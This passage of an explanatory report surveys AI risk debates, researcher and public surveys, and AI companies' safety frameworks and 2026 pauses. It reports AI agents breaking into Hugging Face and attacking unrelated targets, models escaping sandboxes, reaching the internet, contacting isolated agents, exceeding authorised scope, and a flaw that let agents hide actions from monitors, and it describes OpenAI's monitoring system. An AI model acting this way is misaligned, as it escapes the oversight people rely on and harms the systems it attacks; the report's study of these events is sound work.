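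Their distinction would have improved the arguments of 2023, when people often answered claims about probability with accusations about motive. It works best for remedies that address several harms, such as monitoring AI agents, because both sides can support those without agreeing on an order. It helps less when a legislature has time for only one bill and the two sides want different ones. A truce would be more attractive if evidence showed that attention to one kind of risk increases support for dealing with the others, and harder to keep if evidence showed that it reduces that support.

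### The charge of self-interest

Many critics think commentators' motives have to be considered, because the people with the largest audiences run companies that sell AI. Quartz described Amodei's essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". One old accusation is that talk of extinction is advertising, and some critics add that it invites regulation only the largest companies can afford to follow. Another, from Müller and Spielkamp, is that extinction is a convenient worry because it doesn't threaten anyone's profits in the near term. The companies keep making money unless AI escapes control, at which point profits no longer matter, whereas rules on discrimination or working conditions would cost them money immediately.

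Hinton makes nearly the opposite complaint. He told the Guardian that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, understand the risks but don't care because they want the money. According to Fortune (2026), he also thinks that neither researchers nor companies give much thought to where AI will eventually lead. Coxon wrote that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. If Hinton and Coxon are right, commercial pressure leads companies to play down the danger. The same pressure may also lead them to play it up, since a chief executive might want investors to hear how powerful the technology is and regulators to hear that it is under control.

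The risks that company leaders emphasise partly suit their businesses. Hassabis wants to restrict access to powerful systems, which would favour companies that keep their models closed over those that give them away. The bad actors he has in mind seem to be people outside the industry, yet four months before his interview Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance. Amodei's favourite remedy, keeping chips from China, would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The warning about jobs also makes the companies' products look capable, because it implies that they can do the work of expensive staff.

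Other parts of the pattern do not fit the charge well. Amodei calls for higher taxes on the wealth AI creates, possibly including taxes on AI companies, and names those companies among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power. He writes that filters against biological weapons make up close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Müller and Spielkamp's argument also depends on companies talking about extinction without changing what they do. But a company that delayed a model because it feared losing control of it would lose revenue immediately.

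Some people who give the same warning have no product to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the research that makes AI companies valuable. Critics usually charge people like them with helping the companies unintentionally, and NPR (2025) lists what it calls the "useful idiots" rebuttal next to a summary of their argument. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, but Axios reports that he still owned shares in OpenAI. He mentioned that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, and such a ban would presumably reduce the value of those shares.

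A motive doesn't make a warning false, but it does affect how much the warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that a chief executive who benefits from alarm would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were serious, and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, you should raise your estimate to

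(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 per cent

Now suppose that an employee who would lose money by speaking out would do so 50 per cent of the time if the danger were serious, and only 5 per cent of the time if it were not. After hearing from that employee, your estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53 per cent

The numbers are invented, and the second result is too generous for a case like Coxon's. AI companies have thousands of employees, and the public hears from the few who resign in alarm while the many who stay and feel calm go unheard. Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried about AI. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI systems, has said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, but this attraction makes his remark harder to interpret. The senior employees may have seen more evidence, or they may have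 joined early because they were afraid.

Suspicion about motives matters most when outsiders can't check a claim. Axios argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models, but admitted that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise", so readers can reasonably discount them. They have much less reason to discount the payroll records or the findings of AISI, which doesn't sell AI. Self-interest is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the probabilities that company insiders quote than the evidence from the summer's incidents. Optimists can be self-interested too, since a company that expects to replace office workers has good commercial reasons to predict that they will all find better jobs.

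## What researchers and the public put first, and whether one worry displaces another

Executives and campaigners who warn about AI usually gain or lose something if people believe them. Surveys can reach thousands of researchers and ordinary people who have less at stake, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When AI researchers were asked in one survey for their greatest worry, about 3 per cent named existential risk. In another survey, half of a similar group put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable at 5 per cent or more.

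### Researchers' greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London (UCL) study by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), describes what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They collected the names of people who had posted papers on AI and related subjects to an online archive since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The questionnaire was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

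One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read all 3,718 answers and gave each up to three labels. This table shows some of the results.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

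"Malicious use" here means deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, which most other writers call misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues reserve "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, although their example answer, about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", could easily fit either label. Karanam, who did most of the labelling, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described particular cases, so it was often unclear what they meant.

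The order depends partly on how the team divided the answers into labels. Worries about very capable AI are spread over at least four of them. Existential risk, alignment and control, "advanced AI" and human disempowerment total up to 10.4 per cent, which could put them above jobs if combined. Bad use is also split across several labels, but nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so concern about what people do with AI comes first however the labels are grouped.

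O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The list of worries supports this conclusion, but 51 per cent of respondents also agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, which fits it less well. Only 24 per cent disagreed. The questionnaire did not define the term, so some respondents may have had something modest in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than the others to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1) and much less likely to worry about hype (2 per cent against 10).

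The response rate was low. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 per cent, but that includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4.3 per cent of the people they emailed. If researchers who put existential risk first were a third as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be nearly 10 per cent, and if they were three times as likely, it would be about 1 per cent. Even with a bias that large, only a small minority would put existential risk first, though their share could be close to that for malicious use.

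The survey's age is a bigger problem for anyone using it now. The paper came out in March 2026, but respondents answered in the summer of 2024. That was two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so researchers who worried about losing control of AI had no such case to cite.

### Researchers' estimates of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was what probability they "put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who got this version of the question was 5 per cent. A minority gave much higher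 figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question. The second asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years. The median answer to the second version was 10 per cent, five percentage points higher than for the first. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person answered only one version, but a difference of five points evidently means little.

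The same caution applies to the most recent survey. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10 per cent and the mean was 18 per cent, from 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the people contacted took part. The higher median may mean that researchers had become more worried, but they answered a year and a half before the Hugging Face break-in.

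Estimates can depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who came to a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the first question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers'.

### How one person can give both answers

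A researcher might think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction at some point, and also that it will almost certainly make fraud and propaganda worse within two years. She could honestly answer 5 per cent in the AI Impacts survey and rank malicious use first in the UCL survey, because AI Impacts asks for a probability, while UCL asks for a ranking and lets her choose the criterion.

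She is clearly not ranking her worries by expected deaths, since 5 per cent of eight billion people is 400 million. But AI Impacts' main question has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, so she may be imagining an outcome in 2090 that leaves everyone alive. She may also think there is nothing useful to do about it yet.

A question that allows only one answer also leaves out respondents' second choices. If 100 researchers all ranked extinction as the second-greatest danger and split their first choices among fraud, bias and job loss, extinction would score zero.

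AI Impacts' data suggest that many researchers take both extinction and other AI risks seriously. Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. More than half also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The group's *FAQ* adds that researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues than about extinction, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. Neither team asked the same people both questions, which would settle the matter.

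The specialists in the MIT FutureTech study could each pick three risks, and they also put a form of misuse (weapons and cyberattacks) first. Their agreement with the UCL survey is more persuasive because they answered a different question more than a year later.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result does not conflict with the UCL ranking either, because a researcher could favour slowing or stopping development out of fear of job losses, bioweapons or extinction.

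### What the two teams say about each other

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts asks the wrong question. They argue that it treats researchers as though building AI gave them special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain and varied the researchers' opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

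Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected similar complaints about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions. For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't include a mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", noted that AI Impacts had not invited people who publish at the main conferences on AI ethics, who might well have been more worried about discrimination.

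Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that people who fear extinction were more willing to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in the *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was still 5 per cent.

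This last point answers the charge of bias well, but it supports O'Donovan and colleagues' main objection. If people who have hardly considered the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure probably reflects little expertise. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. She argues only that the survey refutes the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, and she is right about that.

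People also handle small probabilities badly. The *FAQ* cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of participants who answered in percentages. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

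Grace also criticises the UCL survey, working from an account the UCL team published in 2025. She calculates its response rate as 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for her own 2023 survey, which paid participants $50. She objects that the UCL team did not appear to measure how respondents differed from people who did not respond, and that it dropped about 20 per cent of the completed questionnaires. The 2026 paper explains how the team chose its sample and says it kept only respondents who had ticked a consent box, which partly answers her objections.

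AI Impacts has the stronger sample, but UCL asked a better question for learning what researchers put first. Neither team asked where extra effort would do the most good.

### Polls of the public

Most polls ask about one harm at a time, so they show how many people worry about each harm but not which one they would deal with first. This table shows results from three polls taken in 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the first two, and *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports the third.

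| Poll | Belief or concern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, United States | Concerned that AI could stir up political chaos | 77% |
| | Concerned that AI will permanently put too many people out of work | 71% |
| Seismic Foundation, five countries, June | Concerned about AI's effect on relationships | 60% |
| | Concerned about AI's effect on jobs | 57% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, United States, October | Think AI is likely to get beyond human control | 63% |
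| | Think AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |

The last column is not a ranking, because some polls measured concern and others measured perceived likelihood, and they covered different countries. The YouGov figures also combine people who said "very likely" with those who said "somewhat likely". Some people who said "somewhat likely" may have meant a 10 per cent chance, in which case the gap between the public and AI researchers is smaller than it looks.

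A better comparison comes from a question that Britain's Office for National Statistics asked in 2023 and O'Donovan and colleagues repeated. It asked people to choose from a list the ways, if any, in which AI could have "a negative impact on people's lives". The British public and the researchers chose the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Next, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social contact. They disagreed far more about the benefits. Among the public, 36 per cent did not think AI could have any positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1 per cent of the researchers.

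People can worry about AI without thinking it matters more than other problems. In the Seismic Foundation's poll of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents placed the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI could reasonably put "unemployment" near the top of such a list and "AI" near the bottom.

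All of these polls came before the events of summer and autumn 2026, so they cannot show whether the Hugging Face break-in or Coxon's resignation changed how the public ranks these risks. A fair test would repeat one of the earlier questions word for word, because replacing "concerned" with "likely" could easily change the answers more than the news did.

### Testing the distraction hypothesis

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether headlines about extinction make people less concerned about discrimination or lost jobs, as they should if people can worry about only so much at once. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present an accidental finding as a predicted one.

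Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

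Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read nothing.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
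| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all were false, about three or four would pass that test by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the two researchers adjusted the p values upwards.

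The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they don't appear to have distracted people from present harms. Distraction should have made the last seven changes negative. Six are positive, and the only one that clearly passes the test is an increase. The most likely explanation is that a frightening article about AI makes people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

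The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p value is just above the usual threshold for significance, so this result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. But the third study, which had more participants, found a small rise. Its unadjusted p value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study. Half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so the effect could be real but confined to Britain, though chance is at least as good an explanation.

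Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people worry more about present harms than about existential ones. In a statement from the University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present harms. But the ratings show only that participants thought AI less capable of causing existential harms and thought those harms less likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about the same. A person can consider a disaster unlikely and still worry about it more than anything else. The impact scale also stops at 10, so anyone who gave misinformation an 8 could not indicate that extinction would be a thousand times worse.

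The UCL survey contains another small piece of evidence against the idea that belief in very powerful AI distracts from everyday concerns. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5 per cent named privacy as a worry, compared with 2 per cent of the other researchers. Distraction should have made the first figure lower than the second. This is only a correlation, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

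### Limited money, news and legislative time

The experiments measured what individuals thought immediately after reading five headlines, so they could not measure the effect of months of coverage or whether institutions respond as individuals do. A person can become more worried about every risk at once, but a newspaper's front page has limited space, so a story about extinction can take the place of one about welfare algorithms.

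More coverage of extinction reduces coverage of present harms only if total coverage of AI grows by less than coverage of extinction does. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles about AI each week, two on extinction and eight on present harms. After a dramatic resignation, it prints five on extinction. If the total stays at ten, the number on present harms falls from eight to five. If the total rises to 15, the number on present harms rises to ten.

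Narayanan helped write the 2023 article with Lazar and Howard that put present harms first, but when the experiments came out in 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction distracted from those harms. He thought it had distracted neither individuals nor the groups that lobby governments. He pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models and also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers. People worried about either kind of harm had gained from the other side's pressure. But by September 2026 the newsletter he co-writes was again arguing that talk of extinction crowds out better-grounded concerns, this time in press coverage.

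These positions are compatible, because a government document can add a second subject more easily than a front page can. But the evidence for each is weak. One executive order cannot show what usually happens, and an order needs no debating time in Congress, where limited time would be most likely to matter. The newsletter compared the attention given to only two news stories. A proper test would count articles on each harm for some months before and after a surge in warnings, such as those of May 2023 or September 2026.

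Some coverage of extinction also raises other concerns. In the week of Coxon's resignation, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explained the danger partly by describing what AI agents were already doing. It quoted David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, on people letting AI decide "who to kill in a war". Anyone counting articles by topic would have to decide whether a piece like this is about extinction, present harms or both.

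Philanthropists commit several times as much to preventing loss of control as to job loss and present harms combined. That is evidence that one worry diverts money from another only if the donors would otherwise have funded work on present harms such as discrimination. Coefficient Giving came to AI through its interest in catastrophic risks, so it might have funded work on pandemics instead. The foundations behind Humanity AI have since set money aside for AI's wider effects on society, which suggests that total funding has grown, though nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction warnings.

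One worry seems most likely to displace another by taking up researchers' time. A graduate who spends ten years on alignment research cannot spend them auditing welfare software, and even a large rise in public concern adds few trained researchers in the short run. A study of what people in each field would have done otherwise could show how often this happens.

### Which warnings people find most compelling

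Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI were most likely to make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average. This format made people choose between messages, whereas in ordinary polls they can say they are very concerned about everything.

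Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. The result for mental health is less reliable because one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled the average down.

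These scores are relative, so a low one means that people preferred the other messages, not that the message had no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to learn what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician, but respondents only chose between sentences on a screen. The focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce much action, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

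The researchers have an interest in the result, since two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and a third works for a communications agency. They also wrote the messages themselves, and a better message about extinction might have scored higher. However, they take existential risk seriously and want governments to reduce it, so the poor result for extinction was not obviously convenient for them.

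They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. These are plausible, but the authors acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. They also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. If the public paid so little attention to extinction, the topic can hardly have distracted them much from other risks.

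That last argument is weaker since Coxon's resignation, which showed that warnings about extinction can attract huge attention. But that attention may not lead to action. SmarterArticles describes readers who took in the news and, within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to obtain rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy. This is almost the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, since attention to present harms would help with existential risk. But they concede the strategy could fail. A government under pressure over children's use of chatbots might introduce only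 an age limit, which would not prevent an agent from breaking out of a test.

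## How AI companies turn a ranking into thresholds, staff and pauses

AI companies rank dangers whenever they decide what to test for, what their engineers should work on and when to hold back a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written part of that ranking into safety frameworks that set conditions for developing and releasing a model. The frameworks concentrate on severe misuse and loss of control, and none sets a level of job loss that would delay a release.

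### How a safety framework works

A company first chooses which harms to track. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Since the rewrite, it has tracked a harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

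The company then sets a capability threshold for each harm by describing an ability that would make the harm much more likely. OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches High if it could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Both levels are based on what a model can do, so OpenAI can act before anyone uses the model to hurt people.

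Next, testers try to find out whether the model has the ability, usually through both automatic tests and attempts by specialists. If it does, the company adds safeguards or withholds the model. At OpenAI, a High rating requires safeguards before release. A Critical rating also requires them during development, because a model that can hack without help could do damage while OpenAI is still testing it. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff assess the risk without safeguards, add the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it.

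A model can therefore cross a threshold and still reach customers. This was already true in 2023, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* let the company release a model if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and keep developing it if the risk was "high" or lower. In both versions, the company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, even though it also wants to sell the model.

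### What the three companies track

The lists below come from OpenAI's 2025 framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in force since July 2026), and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Company | Dangers with a capability threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated AI research |
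| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

All three companies' lists include weapons and automated AI research. Automated research is included, though it harms nobody directly, because it could speed up progress so much that there would be too little time to prepare for anything else.

Persuasion is the clearest case of a harm that one company has moved down its ranking while another has moved it up. OpenAI tracked it from 2023 until April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will now handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The reason seems to be that persuasion doesn't fit all five criteria well, since nobody can easily measure how many votes a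 chatbot has changed, and few false beliefs do sudden, permanent damage.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. Its new category, harmful manipulation, covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably differed in what they wanted their frameworks to do. OpenAI still looks for influence campaigns, but under its framework a model's persuasiveness can no longer delay its release. The specialists in the MIT FutureTech study would probably have agreed with Google, since they put false information among their five most severe risks.

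OpenAI also gives a lower status to much of what people fear about loss of control. Its 2025 framework lists research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track because they do not meet its criteria. These include a model's ability to work alone for long periods, deliberately underperform in tests, copy itself and undermine safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that year, pointed out that cyber was the only tracked category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that schemed but was bad at hacking might therefore never have triggered them.

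In some areas, Google DeepMind has added "tracked capability levels" below the critical ones to get earlier warning, according to an April 2026 update (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first used its Critical rating in the summer of 2026. The 2025 critique had noted that the company had not yet worked out what this rating would require, so OpenAI had to settle many of the details while it was already training a powerful model.

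On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next flagship model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had these capabilities, but it treated the lack of proof that Astra was safe as enough reason to act, much as Price recommends for severe risks.

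The Hugging Face break-in had happened less than a month earlier. Astra played no part in it, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both events. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools.

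Under the new system, software inspects the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which is one of the few published figures for the resources a company devotes to guarding against loss of control.

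OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Working with experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 per cent on a test made from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

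OpenAI's safeguards address both misuse and loss of control. To limit misuse, the company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them in tests where users tried to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI set up decoy targets around very hard tasks like those in the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so a model that passes could still fail in a new way.

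The refusal figure shows why OpenAI adds further layers. Suppose a second filter also misses 8.5 per cent of harmful requests, independently of the first. Only 0.085 × 0.085, or about 0.7 per cent, would get past both. But an attacker who could try 100 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one through:

1 − 0.9928¹⁰⁰ ≈ 51 per cent

The company therefore has to notice the attempts and block the account. OpenAI says it watches high-risk users across conversations for this reason.

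OpenAI judged that all this "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm and began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give approved defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

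In November OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it only to vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated highly severe. Restricted release makes sense for a skill like this, because withholding the model completely would have left those flaws for somebody else to find. It would make less sense for a model that could design a biological virus, because defenders cannot protect people from a new virus as quickly as Mozilla can fix a browser.

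### Pauses and reassigned staff

The Hugging Face incident led the companies to change how they used their staff and computers, as well as their documents. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety. When OpenAI began transferring its research to more secure systems, it transferred safety and alignment work first, and much of the rest had to wait.

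A longer list of pauses followed.

| Date (2026) | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run |
| September | OpenAI | Training and much internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| Autumn | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks |

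The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that agents escaped their enclosures, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

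An outside review gives some reason for caution about those repairs. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the fixes.

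GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company withholding a finished model because of its behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had called the previous version its most aligned model to date, so good behaviour in one version evidently does not guarantee it in the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back and says every model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

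Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers in August. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it moved more than 100 technical staff in November from teams that make models more capable to safety projects such as alignment. The two groups may overlap, so the figures cannot simply be added. Moving staff off the work that gives the company its lead is better evidence of its priorities than a statement of concern.

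### The two essays on pacing

Amodei explained Anthropic's change of direction on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He names loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption as risks, and argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that precautions can catch up. Employees of AI companies wrote their own open letter with nearly the same title, "Pacing the Frontier".

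AI's growing role in building its successors had persuaded him, as had the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage through lasting networks of hijacked computers. Damage on that scale would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

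Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) quotes Sam Altman promising to admit such evaluators too. Amodei also proposed that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits, then seek an agreement with other countries, including China.

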